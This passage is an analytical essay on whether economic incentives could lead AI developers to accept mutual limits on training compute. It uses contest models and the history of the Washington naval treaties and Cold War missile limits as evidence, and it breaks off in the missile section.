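# Economic incentives for AI developers to accept limits on training compute

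## The cost argument for mutual limits

Training compute is the number of calculations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single piece of arithmetic such as multiplying two numbers. Frontier developers, the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, spend billions of dollars on the chips and data centers that do this arithmetic, and they spend much of it because their rivals do. This suggests a financial reason for restraint, separate from safety, because if all of them spent less, each might save money without losing its position. Cold War strategists reasoned similarly about missiles, but whether the argument applies to AI is an open question.

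### What a limit would restrict

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists data, algorithms and compute as three technical inputs to an AI system. Training takes more computation than any other part of development. The revenue comes from inference, which is running the finished model to answer users after training ends.

Developers have kept raising training compute because general performance improves predictably as they apply more of it, though with diminishing returns. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models performance as a constant times compute raised to some power. In one of its examples the power is one half, so a developer needs four times the compute to double performance. A developer's share of the total performance of all developers decides the winner in the model, so a developer that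 keeps its compute constant loses share whenever a rival buys more.

A compute cap is a rule that no training run may use more than a stated amount of compute. It is one kind of scale limit, an agreed ceiling on the inputs to AI development. Other scale limits would restrict the number of chips a developer owns or the share of its compute that goes to research.

These limits differ in how much money they save. A ceiling on chips directly cuts capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as data centers). A cap on single training runs may not, since a developer can do more runs under the cap or use the same chips for inference. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a common rule on research shares, under which every lab's stock of chips keeps growing and the lab only divides it differently among customers, capability research and safety research.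 Such a rule could slow a race considerably without reducing any lab's spending on hardware.

Compute attracts proposals of this sort because it is physical, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. Sastry and colleagues point out that large-scale training takes thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity. They add that regulators can count computing power, sellers can withhold chips from buyers, and a handful of firms dominate key steps in making the chips. One mechanism they discuss would build compute caps into the hardware by physically limiting the networking between chips.

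### Two firms and a prize of 100

According to the cost argument, the expense of a race gives rivals a financial reason to agree on limits. If spending mainly determines who is ahead, its value to a firm depends on how much its rivals spend, so two firms that both halve their budgets keep the same relative position.

The standard economic model for this is the contest, in which rivals spend to win shares of a prize and each rival's share depends on its spending relative to the others'. The textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests* traces the idea to Gordon Tullock, who argued in 1967 that firms competing to secure a monopoly use up most of the monopoly's profits in the process. The same arithmetic applies whether the prize is divisible, like a market, or indivisible, in which case each share is a chance of winning it.

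Take two firms and a prize of 100. One firm spends x, its rival spends y, and each wins a share equal to its share of total spending. The first firm's profit is

100 × x/(x + y) − x.

One more unit of spending raises the firm's revenue by 100 × y/(x + y)². The firm should keep spending until that figure falls to 1, the cost of the unit. The firms are alike, so in equilibrium x and y are equal, and the expression simplifies to 25/x, which equals 1 when x is 25. Each firm therefore spends 25, wins half the prize and earns 50 − 25 = 25. Corchón's general formula for any number of equal rivals, in *The theory of contests*, gives the same figure. Together, the two firms spend 50, which is half the prize.

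Now suppose both firms accept a cap of 10. They still split the prize evenly, so each earns 50 − 10 = 40, which is 15 more than before.

But each firm could earn more by cheating. If its rival spends 10, a firm spending x gains 1,000/(x + 10)² from an extra unit of spending. That gain equals the unit's cost of 1 when x + 10 is the square root of 1,000, or about 31.6, so the cheating firm does best by spending about 21.6. It wins 21.6/31.6 of the prize, about 68.4, and makes a profit of about 46.8. The firm that kept to the cap gets about 31.6 of the prize and earns about 21.6, less than it would have made in an open race. If the two firms met only once, both would foresee this and the cap would fail.

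*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission's competition department, explains how firms that compete repeatedly can keep prices high without an explicit agreement, because each expects that undercutting would start a price war. The same reasoning applies to a cap. Suppose that a single breach ends the deal for good, and let d be the value a firm puts today on one unit of next period's profit. A firm that cheats gains about 6.8 once (46.8 instead of 40), then loses 15 in every later period (25 instead of 40). Those losses are worth 15 × d/(1 − d) today. They are at least as large as the gain when d/(1 − d) is at least about 0.45, which means d is at least about 0.31.

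That threshold is low, since a firm that values next year's profit at only 0.31 of this year's faces an interest rate of roughly 220 percent. The threshold is 0.5 in the simplest price agreement that Ivaldi and colleagues analyze, because a firm that slightly undercuts its rival takes the whole market, rather than only the share it would gain here by outspending its rival. The same steps give a threshold of 0.43 for a cap of 5 and 0.57 for a cap of 1, so the stricter caps, which would save the most money, are also the most vulnerable to cheating.

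### Conditions

Impatience is hardly an obstacle to mutual limits, so nearly all the difficulty lies in the model's assumptions. These are that spending is mostly rivalrous, that each side can detect the other's cheating and still punish it afterwards, that the parties do not spend the savings on other inputs, and that they are similar enough to agree on shares.

Spending is rivalrous when it shifts shares of the prize between firms without changing the prize's size. It is doubtful that AI spending fits this description. *Search Contests* (2026), a theoretical paper on rivals who compete through costly search, assumes a fixed prize for simplicity but acknowledges that an AI laboratory's earnings depend on the quality of what it finds and that more than one laboratory can profit. To that extent, spending on training compute buys something the industry would lose if every firm stopped, and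 part of the 15 that the cap appears to save is not a real saving.

The condition can also fail if compute has little effect on the shares. With the exponent of one half from Jensen and colleagues in Corchón's formula, a firm must quadruple its spending to double its weight in the contest. Each firm then spends 12.5 in an open race and earns 37.5, so a cap of 10 would raise its earnings by only 2.5. The cost argument is strongest when spending largely determines the shares and the size of the market is fixed, but a developer may believe that neither is true.

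Detection matters because a cheater profits until someone notices. If a breach stays hidden for two periods, the threshold in the example rises from 0.31 to about 0.56, and with four periods it reaches about 0.75. False alarms also harm agreements. Ivaldi and colleagues describe a market in which sales sometimes collapse by bad luck, and a firm that sells nothing can't tell whether its rival has cheated. The firms therefore have to fight occasional price wars even when neither has cheated, and if bad luck occurs in more than half of all periods, they can't sustain any agreement. AI developers could have the same problem, because a rival's surprisingly strong model may come from forbidden compute or from a better algorithm.

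Partly for this reason, the same economists judge collusion on research and development "very unlikely". Firms cannot easily observe each other's research, and its results are uncertain and slow to arrive. That judgment applies less to a compute cap, which restricts a countable input rather than the research itself. A cap looks more like an agreement among manufacturers to build less capacity, which the economists think is possible, though with more caveats than an agreement on output.

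The main caveat is that punishment may not deter a breach that rivals cannot undo. In the worked example, the cheater loses 15 a period because the rival goes back to spending 25 and the two are equals again. But if a manufacturer secretly builds a huge plant, its rivals find out too late to prevent it. Ivaldi and colleagues report that if the plant lasts forever and demand never grows, there is no scope for collusion at all. Collusion becomes possible again if demand grows or the plant wears out, since firms must then keep adding capacity and can retaliate when they do. For AI, the worry is a permanent lead, which rivals could not undo once a developer had it. A firm that expects to gain one from a single forbidden training run has no reason to fear the end of the deal.

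A cap on compute saves firms less if they can spend on other inputs instead. Suppose another input, perhaps better data, gives 80 percent as much advantage per unit of money as compute does. With compute capped at 10, each firm buys the other input until an extra unit no longer pays, which happens when its total effort is worth 20 units of compute. Making up the missing 10 units costs 12.5, so each firm spends 22.5 in total and makes a profit of 27.5. Only 2.5 of the original saving of 15 remains. If the other input were less than 40 percent as good as compute, firms would not buy it and would keep the whole saving.

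This kind of substitution, moving effort from a limited input to an unrestricted one, has a close parallel in campaign finance, where the results are less favorable to limits. Pastine and Pastine describe earlier work on contests in which every contributor pays, win or lose. In these contests, if the politician has no policy preference, a cap on direct donations changes neither the outcome nor the lobbyists' costs as long as some less efficient way of giving stays open. How much a limit saves therefore depends on the form of the contest as well as on the substitutes. Sastry and colleagues count progress in algorithms and hardware among the limits of governing AI through compute, and better algorithms are the obvious investment for a developer whose compute is capped.

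Firms with unequal costs must also agree on what the cap should be. Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100, and one pays 1 for a unit of compute while the other pays 2. In an open race, the lower-cost firm buys 22.2 units and the higher-cost firm buys 11.1. They split the prize two to one and earn profits of 44.4 and 11.1. The lower-cost firm would refuse an equal cap of 10 units, because it would then get half the prize and its profit would fall to 40. Capping the lower-cost firm at 10 units and the other at 5 keeps the shares the same and raises profits to 56.7 and 23.3. Both firms would gain from this deal, but to reach it they must agree on who is ahead and by how much, and each has an incentive to exaggerate its position.

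A poorly designed cap can even raise spending. In *Caps on Political Lobbying* (1998), Yeon-Koo Che and Ian Gale examined two lobbyists who value a political prize differently. A cap that restrains the one who values it more gives the other a real chance of winning, so he competes more aggressively and their total spending may rise. Che and Gale (2006) returned to the result after two critics had shown that a cap has no effect if lobbyists can still exceed it at somewhat greater expense. A compute cap enforced by a modest fine might likewise have no effect.

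Evidence is mixed on how similar the parties to an agreement have to be. *Tacit Collusion, Firm Asymmetries and Numbers* (Davies, Olczak and Coles, 2007) found that when the European Commission feared a merger would lead to unspoken coordination, the market was usually one with two firms of roughly equal size. Yet Davies and Olczak note that prosecuted cartels have six members on average, often of very different sizes, probably because cartel members talk and can bargain over shares. A compute cap would also be an explicit agreement, so the cartels are probably the better guide, although the sample leaves out those that never reached a court.

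The number of developers still matters. With three equal firms, and a cap set at the same fraction of open-race spending as before, the threshold in the worked example rises from 0.31 to about 0.40. A developer outside the agreement is a bigger problem for it than a third member would be, because the outsider can take the prize while the members hold back. Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that collusion cannot last in a market that newcomers can enter freely.

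### Saving money, avoiding danger, holding back competitors

Even where all these conditions hold, a firm or a government may agree to a limit for reasons other than saving money. If the parties to a treaty signed it out of fear, we can learn little from it about whether cost alone would have led them to sign.

Arms control has always had several purposes. Michael Krepon's *On the Objectives of Arms Control* (Arms Control Wonk, 2018) cites three that Thomas Schelling and Morton Halperin listed in 1961: avoiding a war that neither side wants, reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes anyway. The strategist Bernard Brodie was most sympathetic to saving money. Krepon thinks the savings from nuclear treaties proved "mostly ephemeral", because governments often went on spending sprees to win over the Senate or to exploit loopholes, and that savings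 were never the main point. This is one experienced advocate's judgment, and the essay does not add up what the treaties saved or cost, but it gives a reason not to treat a signed treaty as proof of the cost argument.

The wish to avoid disaster can lead firms to accept a limit even when development costs nothing. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that pay nothing for research but whose advancing technology may set off a disaster that permanently wipes out both firms' profits. When the risk is high relative to the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if and only if its rival stops. An agreement to stop therefore hardly needs punishment, but each firm must be able to see whether the other has stopped. If they see this immediately, neither advances the technology beyond a definite point. If they learn it too slowly, there are equilibria in which both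 keep racing until disaster strikes.

Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would back a pause if every competitor paused too and answered, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he would prefer that and that it would be better for the world. Neither quoted answer is about money.

In Gan's model, a catastrophe at any lab ruins all of them, but each of three labs counts only a third of the risk that its own speed adds, and arriving earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize. A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the cumulative hazard, a running total of the monthly risk, by at least 0.083. Labs under a common rule would accept the month for a reduction of 0.0025. Most of the gap, 0.075, comes from the contest for the prize. These figures belong to an illustrative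 scenario with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed. The contest accounts for 91 percent of the extra catastrophe risk from racing if Gan removes it before the neglect of shared risk, but 39 percent if he removes it after. Still, the model shows that labs can fear the same disaster and keep racing, and that a binding rule can appeal to them even though it doesn't change their hardware costs.

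Holding back competitors is the least friendly motive for mutual limits, and it is easy to mistake for a desire to save money. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), an essay on why great powers negotiate over weapons, treats seeking advantage as a separate purpose alongside disarmament and stability. A state can press for stricter limits on its adversary than on itself, or propose an equal ban on the type of weapon in which its adversary is strongest.

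In the example of the two unequal firms, the higher-cost firm would welcome an equal cap of 10 units, which raises its profit from 11.1 to 30. Only 2.2 of that gain comes from lower spending, which falls from 22.2 to 20. The other 16.7 is prize money taken from its rival. The firm could still truthfully tell the public that the cap cuts its costs. A leading firm can also use a cap to gain at its rivals' expense, by proposing one that newcomers would hit before they caught up.

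One agreement can serve several of these motives at once. The essay's example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed to limit missile defenses. Advocates of disarmament, of stability and of advantage could all support it. Such overlap makes agreements easier to reach but harder to interpret. An analysis of the battleship treaties, the missile treaties and the bargains among companies therefore needs to establish which of the five conditions held and whether the parties wanted savings, safety or advantage.

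## Battleship limits, 1899 to 1936

Governments complained about the cost of armaments for decades before they agreed to limit any. Russia proposed a freeze in 1898, and Britain offered Germany a pause in battleship building in 1912 and 1913, but neither proposal led to an agreement. In 1922 the five largest naval powers signed a treaty that almost completely stopped battleship construction. Governments were short of money on each occasion, so expense alone cannot explain why only the last attempt succeeded.

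### Russia's proposal for a freeze

In August 1898 Count Muraviev, the Russian foreign minister, gave the foreign envoys in St. Petersburg a note from Tsar Nicholas II proposing a conference on armaments. In the note, which Econlib's *The Czar and Disarmament* reprints in full, the tsar complained that governments were spending millions on weapons that a single discovery could make worthless. In a second note, in January 1899, Russia suggested that no state enlarge its forces or military budget for a fixed term, and that new types of firearm be banned.

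Russia had the largest army budget in Europe, £30.8 million in 1898, and a poor population to pay for it. Budget tables from that year show it spending about 7.5 francs per inhabitant on its army and navy, compared with 17.5 in Germany and 24 in France. New artillery threatened to add to the burden. According to *New Light on the Peace Conference*, a 1907 article in the Wairarapa Age newspaper, the idea of a conference began when the war minister, General Kuropatkin, suggested that Russia and Austria both do without the new heavy guns. The finance minister, Sergei Witte, took up the suggestion. An EBSCO reference article reports that he hoped a ten-year moratorium would bring the leading military powers down to Russia's level.

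*Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899* (Hawkins, 1986) describes a more modest aim of stopping the growth of armaments without upsetting the balance of power. But a freeze would have favored Russia, because its rivals could more easily afford the next generation of guns. Russia wanted both to save money and to avoid falling behind.

The 1899 Hague conference reached important conclusions on the peaceful settlement of disputes, but on armaments it resolved only that limits on military spending were "extremely desirable". Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, recalled this failure in a speech printed in Harding and Hughes's *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921). He added that before the second Hague conference, in 1907, the German government declared itself "absolutely opposed" to the question of disarmament, and its emperor threatened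 to send no delegates. That conference noted that military spending had risen in almost every country and confirmed the earlier resolution.

A freeze appeals most to a state that expects to fall behind. Germany had a fast-growing economy and had just passed a law to build a battle fleet, so it had little reason to accept one.

### The Anglo-German race

Britain spent £22.2 million on its navy in 1897, about three times as much as Germany spent in 1898. By 1914 Britain was spending about £47 million and Germany about £22 million. Much of the money went into capital ships, meaning battleships and the faster, more lightly armored battle cruisers. HMS *Dreadnought*, which Britain completed in 1906, made every earlier battleship obsolete, including Britain's own.

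In March 1912 Winston Churchill, the minister in charge of the British navy, publicly offered in Parliament to build no capital ships in 1913 if Germany took a "naval holiday" and built none that year. He expected that otherwise Germany would begin three and Britain would begin five in reply. He repeated the idea in March 1913. That October he proposed that Britain delay its next four ships, and Germany its next two, by twelve months.

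The holiday would have saved both countries money but also preserved Britain's lead. Kaiser Wilhelm II replied that such arrangements were possible only between allies. Earlier in 1912 his government had offered to slow its building if Britain promised to stay neutral in a continental war, and Britain had refused. German officials also objected that shipyards without orders would have to dismiss their workers, and that Germany would still have to pay for the postponed ships later.

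Germany slowed down anyway, from four new capital ships a year between 1908 and 1911 to two or three a year after that. Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the navy office, wanted a faster pace, but the chancellor and the treasury cut back his 1912 program. The army won a very large expansion in 1913, and by 1914 it cost about four times as much as the navy. Britain kept its lead without a treaty by outspending a rival that also had to pay for a large army, but it saved no money.

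A government that can't afford an arms race doesn't necessarily settle for peace. Ferguson argues in *Niall Ferguson on finance and the causes of the war* that the decisive factor pushing Germany into war in 1914 was its leaders' belief that they could not win the arms race against their continental neighbors. If he is right, financial strain eased the naval rivalry but made the wider conflict worse.

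### Three building programs, 1916 to 1921

Germany's defeat ended its challenge at sea. By 1919 the United States, Britain and Japan, which had fought on the same side, were planning fleets against one another.

The American program was the largest. In 1916 Congress approved ten battleships and six battle cruisers, and President Woodrow Wilson wanted a navy "incomparably the greatest" in the world. The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later* explains that he continued the program after the war because he thought a country outside the new League of Nations would have to arm itself. The United States could afford it. In Teaching American History's *A Naval View of the Washington Treaties, April 1922*, a naval critic put the navy's share of federal revenue at less than a tenth.

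But Congress was reluctant to pay. Jon T. Hoffman, a Marine Corps major who taught history at the Naval Academy, describes how Congress rejected Wilson's request in 1919 to double the program. It also slowed the building of ships it had already approved and cut spending on sailors below what the existing fleet needed.

Britain still had the strongest navy, and David Lloyd George, the prime minister, hated the thought of losing first place. But his cabinet had decided in August 1919 to stop work on new ships, and that year it told the armed services to plan for ten years without a great war. In 1921 the economy shrank by 9.7 percent. Lloyd George feared that the Americans would outbuild Britain and might also demand harsh terms for repaying its war debt. Even newspapers that usually supported the navy wanted cuts. The prime minister was so determined to restrain his admirals that he offered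 Lord Rothermere, a newspaper owner who had attacked "the folly of the big battleship", the post of navy minister.

Japan was under the greatest strain. Its navy wanted an "eight-eight fleet" of eight modern battleships and eight battle cruisers, and the naval budget grew from ¥85 million in 1915 to ¥484 million in 1921. The National Interest puts the 1921 figure at almost a third of the national budget, while the critic of 1922 wrote that the navy took nearly half of the national revenue. Both could be right only if the government was spending about one and a half times its revenue, so the lower figure is probably more accurate. The economy contracted by more than 8 percent in 1921.

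Admiral Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who had designed Japan's eight-eight plan, complained that national wealth had not kept up with naval spending. Costlow (2022), in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference*, quotes him as saying that Japan had no chance of building the fleet and that he wanted to scrap the plan when he could. According to The Diplomat's *Will a New Washington Naval Treaty Stop the South China Sea Arms Race* (2017), the race stood a good chance of bankrupting Britain and Japan, while the United States could afford it but had little interest in it.

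The pressure for a conference came from Congress. William Borah, a Republican senator from Idaho, introduced a resolution asking the president to invite Britain and Japan to negotiate a substantial reduction in naval spending and building, and Congress passed it overwhelmingly. Warren Harding, who had become president in March 1921, had called for a big navy and wanted to finish the battle cruisers. He gave way to Congress, but he also saw that if Britain and Japan refused a generous American offer, he could blame them and ask Congress to pay for the ships.

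### Hughes's offer and the treaty

The conference opened in Washington on November 12, 1921. Harding told the delegates that the "hard facts of excessive cost" were reason enough to reduce armaments. The delegates expected Hughes to follow with a speech of welcome, but he instead named the ships that each navy should give up, starting with the US Navy's.

The United States would scrap 15 capital ships under construction, on which it had already spent over $330 million, and 15 older ones. Britain would abandon four large battle cruisers that it had not yet begun and scrap 19 older ships. Japan would scrap seven new ships and ten old ones and drop its plans for eight more. No country would build capital ships for at least ten years. The Spectator (1921) counted 66 ships in all, apparently leaving out the four British battle cruisers.

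Most of the bargaining that followed was about relative strength rather than savings. Japan's navy wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage, and the Americans insisted on 60. Japan accepted 60 after the United States and Britain agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands, including Guam and the Philippines.

Japan also insisted on keeping the *Mutsu*, a brand-new battleship funded largely by public donations. To preserve the ratio, the United States completed two more ships and Britain obtained the right to build two new ones. This single exception added four other ships to the fleets, although all three navies agreed to scrap older ones in exchange.

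The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty on February 6, 1922. Its text appears in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), part of the Foreign Relations of the United States series. The table compares Hughes's opening offer with the treaty's ceilings.

| Country | Capital ships to give up under Hughes's offer | Their tonnage | Treaty ceiling, capital ships (tons) | Treaty ceiling, aircraft carriers (tons) |
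|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 30 | 845,740 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| British Empire | 23 | 583,375 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 17 | 448,928 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | none | none | 175,000 | 60,000 |
| Italy | none | none | 175,000 | 60,000 |

No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. These limits were easy to define because all the parties regarded the battleship as the basic unit of naval power. They were also fairly easy to check without inspectors, because a battleship takes years to build and is hard to hide at sea.

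Smaller warships could be no larger than 10,000 tons and could carry no gun above 8 inches, but a navy could build as many as it liked. Hughes had asked for total tonnage limits on cruisers, destroyers and submarines too. France would not accept a low limit on submarines, and Britain then refused to limit the ships that hunted them.

### What the treaty saved

Scrapping old ships was a smaller sacrifice than it looked. The critic of 1922 calculated that over half of the 1.65 million tons due for destruction was in ships too old, slow or weakly armed for a modern battle. Some American naval authorities had already wanted to scrap 15 old battleships to make the fleet more efficient. The large savings had to come from new ships the navies never finished or never began.

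The most detailed American calculation comes from a prize essay for the U.S. Naval Institute, submitted in December 1932 by a writer who wanted to abandon the treaties. The writer estimated that completing seven battleships and five battle cruisers would have cost $306 million. Two purpose-built aircraft carriers would have added $50 million, for a total of $356 million. Against this the writer set $380 million that the government had spent or committed because of the treaties:

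- $27 million for scrapping ships
- $70 million for modernizing old battleships
- $70 million for turning two unfinished battle cruisers into aircraft carriers
- $213 million for 15 new cruisers

On these figures the treaties cost the United States about $24 million.

Over half of this bill is for cruisers, and the writer admits that the navy might have built them without the treaty. Without the cruisers, the result becomes a saving of $189 million. The calculation also leaves out crews and fuel for the additional capital ships, as well as any ships the Americans would have started later if Britain and Japan had responded to the first group, as Hughes expected them to. The treaty therefore probably saved the United States money on construction, though less than its supporters claimed. The $127 million that the writer thought the government had already spent on the abandoned ships was lost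 either way. That figure is far below the $330 million that Hughes had given for a slightly longer list.

The treaty's share of the saving is harder to determine. American naval spending fell to a sixth of its 1918 level, but 1918 was a war year and Congress had started cutting long before the conference. Costlow concludes that the treaty mostly confirmed decisions the governments had already made. Hoffman, who rates the treaty much more highly, agrees that the American and British navies would have been no bigger without it.

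I don't think this settles the matter in Costlow's favor, since a legislature can cut more freely when its rivals are cutting too.

Harding expected Congress to support the building program if Britain or Japan refused limits, and the treaty removed that danger. The treaty may have saved money mainly by letting all three governments safely make cuts they already wanted.

### Why the powers signed

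Historians disagree about how much money mattered. Roger Dingman, writing for the U.S. Naval Institute, thinks that the governments came to Washington to gain political advantage at home, and that Harding in particular needed to reassert his leadership. But Borah's resolution was about naval spending, and so were the complaints in the British newspapers. In both countries, cost influenced the government largely through domestic politics.

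The American decision is the hardest to explain by cost, because the United States could have won the race. But it had another reason to make a deal, because American officials feared that Britain might have to join a war on the side of Japan, its ally. According to the 1932 essay, the United States sacrificed ships partly in exchange for an end to that alliance. At the conference, Britain and Japan replaced the alliance with a looser pact that included the United States and France.

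For Japan, the ban on new fortifications may have been worth more than a better ratio. The critic of 1922 estimated that an American fleet without a base in the region would be powerless more than about 2,000 miles west of Hawaii, and Guam is 3,300 miles from Hawaii. The critic said the argument over a 60 or 70 percent ratio obscured Japan's real objective. But the Americans gave up less than this suggests. Hughes believed that Congress would never pay for major bases in Guam and the Philippines in peacetime, and according to The National Interest, he was right.

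American codebreakers were also reading Japanese telegrams during the talks. According to Dingman, the telegrams confirmed press reports about what Japan would need in order to accept 60 percent. This helped Hughes hold out for his ratio, but it does not explain why Japan was willing to accept so little.

Japan was willing to accept limits because it expected to do worse without a treaty. Senior naval officials at home told Katō that a breakdown in the talks would intensify the arms race and that Japan could not match the United States in numbers. *The Challenge of Tripolar Arms Competition* (Maurer and Maurer, 2023) quotes a similar remark by Austen Chamberlain, the British finance minister, who had little doubt that the Americans would outstrip Britain. An encyclopedia article, *Washington Naval Treaty*, states that Japan began the talks with 55 percent as many capital ships as the United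 States and an economy 18 percent as large. A ceiling of 60 percent of the American level was therefore favorable to Japan.

Costlow argues that governments negotiate because they fear losing an arms race, not just because they fear having to run one. For Britain and Japan the two fears were closely connected, because both expected to lose for lack of money. Germany was also losing a race it could not afford in 1912, but it turned down the naval holiday. It wanted a political guarantee, which Britain refused to give. In 1922, expense made an agreement attractive to Britain and Japan, but Japan also needed to feel safe with a smaller fleet. The ban on fortifications gave it some of the security it would otherwise have sought from more battleships.

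### Cruisers, carriers and submarines

The competition soon moved to ships that the treaty did not limit. This kind of substitution can undo the savings from any limit. By 1926 Britain had laid down seven 10,000-ton cruisers and Japan had laid down 12 cruisers of various sizes, while the United States had begun none. Hoffman reports that in 1927 Japan had 214,000 tons of modern cruisers in service or under construction, compared with 155,000 for the United States. The historian Sadao Asada, whom Costlow quotes, wrote that the Japanese navy intended its heavy cruisers as substitutes for battleships.

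The 10,000-ton limit made these ships expensive because designers used costly weight-saving methods to fit in as much speed, armor and firepower as possible. According to the 1932 essay, the first American cruisers of this type cost about $1,400 a ton, and a later type was expected to cost over $1,800. Even so, the 15 cruisers in the essay's calculation cost only about 70 percent of what the navy would have needed to finish the 12 capital ships, so substitution used up much of the saving on new ships but not all of it.

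Aircraft carriers were an unusual substitute because they turned out to be better than the weapon they replaced. The treaty let each country save money by converting into carriers two capital ships it would otherwise have had to scrap. The Americans converted the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, at a final cost of about $90 million for the pair, and Japan converted the *Akagi* and the *Kaga*. The admirals would still have preferred battleships. According to Hoffman, the American navy's general board put modernizing battleships first in its budget requests and new carriers last. He thinks the *Lexington* and the *Saratoga*, forerunners of the carriers that won the Pacific war, would not have existed without the treaty.

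Hughes did not try to limit naval aircraft. He explained in his proposal that a limit would not be feasible because a navy could easily adapt some types of commercial aircraft.

The treaty also set no tonnage limit on submarines. The critic of 1922 warned that Japan was building some that could cross the Pacific, operate off the American coast for a month and return without refueling. The American navy, which could no longer count on bases in the western Pacific, worked on longer-range submarines of its own. By removing one expensive form of competition, the treaty had made several cheaper ones more attractive.

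### The London treaty and Japan's exit

The three powers tried to agree on cruiser limits at Geneva in 1927 and failed. Britain insisted on keeping more cruisers than the others, and Japan wanted a better ratio than it had received in Washington. An American admiral threatened the Japanese with a race backed by his country's "unlimited wealth". Churchill, who had once proposed the naval holiday and was now finance minister, dismissed the quarrel as one over "silly little cruisers". He argued that each country's economic circumstances were the real limit on its navy.

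The stock-market crash of October 1929 made an agreement more attractive. Governments then believed that spending cuts would restore prosperity, and Dingman writes that naval limits seemed the easiest way to make them.

The London treaty of 1930 extended the limits on the United States, Britain and Japan to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. It also barred new capital ships through 1936 (NavWeaps, *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*). Japan was allowed about 70 percent of American strength in the smaller ships overall, a little over 60 percent in heavy cruisers, and equality in submarines. Hoffman notes that the treaty mostly capped the navies at their existing levels instead of reducing them.

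The Japanese government got the London Naval Treaty of 1930 ratified, but the treaty's supporters suffered for it. Admiral Katō Kanji, the chief of the navy staff (not the Katō who was navy minister in 1922), insisted on a full 70 percent of American cruiser strength. Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi replied that Japan could not win the race that would follow if the talks failed, and he needed the emperor's help to get the treaty through. An attacker shot Hamaguchi soon afterwards, and he died of the wound months later. Over the next few years, Katō Kanji's faction drove the treaty's supporters out of influential posts in the navy.

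In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It demanded the same upper limit for all three navies, and when Britain and the United States refused, its delegates walked out of a second London conference on January 15, 1936. Japan was still much poorer than the United States, so the cost argument implied that it would stay in the treaty.

The change came partly because governments had come to think differently about spending. In the 1920s their economists held that cutting armaments would help the economy. Dingman points out that by the mid-1930s deficit spending had revived growth, most quickly in Japan, and that building warships was one way to spend. Takahashi Korekiyo, who as prime minister had welcomed the savings from the Washington treaty, was finance minister again and still opposed large increases for the armed services. Rebel soldiers murdered him in February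 1936.

Another reason, according to Maurer and Maurer, is that Japan's naval leaders had decided American wealth would matter little if American politicians would not spend it on ships. They had some evidence for this. From 1923 to 1932 Congress authorized fewer ships than the treaties allowed, and in 1936 the United States was still more than 50,000 tons below its limit for aircraft carriers. A rich country can deter a poorer one from racing only if the poorer country believes the rich one will race.

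The belief was wrong. In 1934 Congress approved more than a hundred ships over eight years, and by 1939 the United States had more warships under construction than Japan. A Japanese government paper of September 1941, quoted by Costlow, predicted that the American navy would surpass Japan's after the autumn of 1942 and that waiting would mean surrender without a fight. Japan attacked in December 1941, partly because it expected to lose the arms race. On Ferguson's account, Germany went to war in 1914 partly for the same reason.

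### Failure or limited success

The 1932 essay was an early argument that the treaties had failed. It said that the United States had spent more money for a weaker fleet, and proposed that future agreements limit naval spending directly and let each country choose its ships. A spending limit would have dealt with substitution between types of ship, but governments would have had to trust one another's accounts. After the Second World War, the naval historian Samuel Eliot Morison blamed the treaties for leaving Guam and the Philippines defenseless.

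Costlow also argues that the treaties weakened deterrence, because Congress hesitated to pay for ships that the next conference might abolish, and the slow start on rearmament gave Japan an opportunity to strike. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that the 1922 treaty only ratified what governments had already decided. Both can be true if the treaty changed little at first and held the democracies back later, but then he needs to show that Congress would have funded more ships in the 1930s without it.

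Hoffman doubts that it would have. In his view, thrift and pacifism kept the American and British fleets small, while the treaties restrained Japan, the one country eager to build. Japan completed no new battleships during the 15-year building holiday. It cheated by understating the displacement of new cruisers by up to 3,000 tons, but the two converted American carriers were also 3,000 tons over the limit. Japan began building the giant battleship *Yamato* in 1937, after the treaties had expired, so the ship was not a violation, though it is a common example of Japanese cheating.

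Hoffman's case is stronger if the treaty is judged by its own aims. The signatories wrote that they wanted to contribute to peace and "to reduce the burdens of competition in armament". Dingman reports that present-day historians generally agree the system improved relations and lowered defense spending while it lasted, although it never ended the rivalry between the navies. The system lasted as long as Japan's leaders thought a naval race would be both expensive and unwinnable, and by 1936 the men who thought so had died or lost power.

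## Missile limits between the United States and the Soviet Union

In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up most of their missile defenses and freeze the number of their long-range missile launchers. In 1987 they agreed to destroy all their land-based missiles of shorter and intermediate range. American officials had doubted for years before the 1972 agreement that missile defense was worth its cost. By 1987 the Soviet economy, unlike the American one, was in serious trouble.

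### A defense that cost more than the attack

In 1960 the US Army began asking for an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system, which tracks incoming warheads by radar and fires interceptor missiles at them. Robert McNamara, the secretary of defense from 1961, kept refusing. Spinardi (2010), in *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard*, gives three reasons. McNamara expected the equipment to become obsolete quickly, and he feared a race between defensive and offensive weapons. His estimates of American deaths in a nuclear war also suggested that a dollar spent on interceptors would save fewer lives than a dollar spent on civil defense or on getting American missiles past Soviet defenses.

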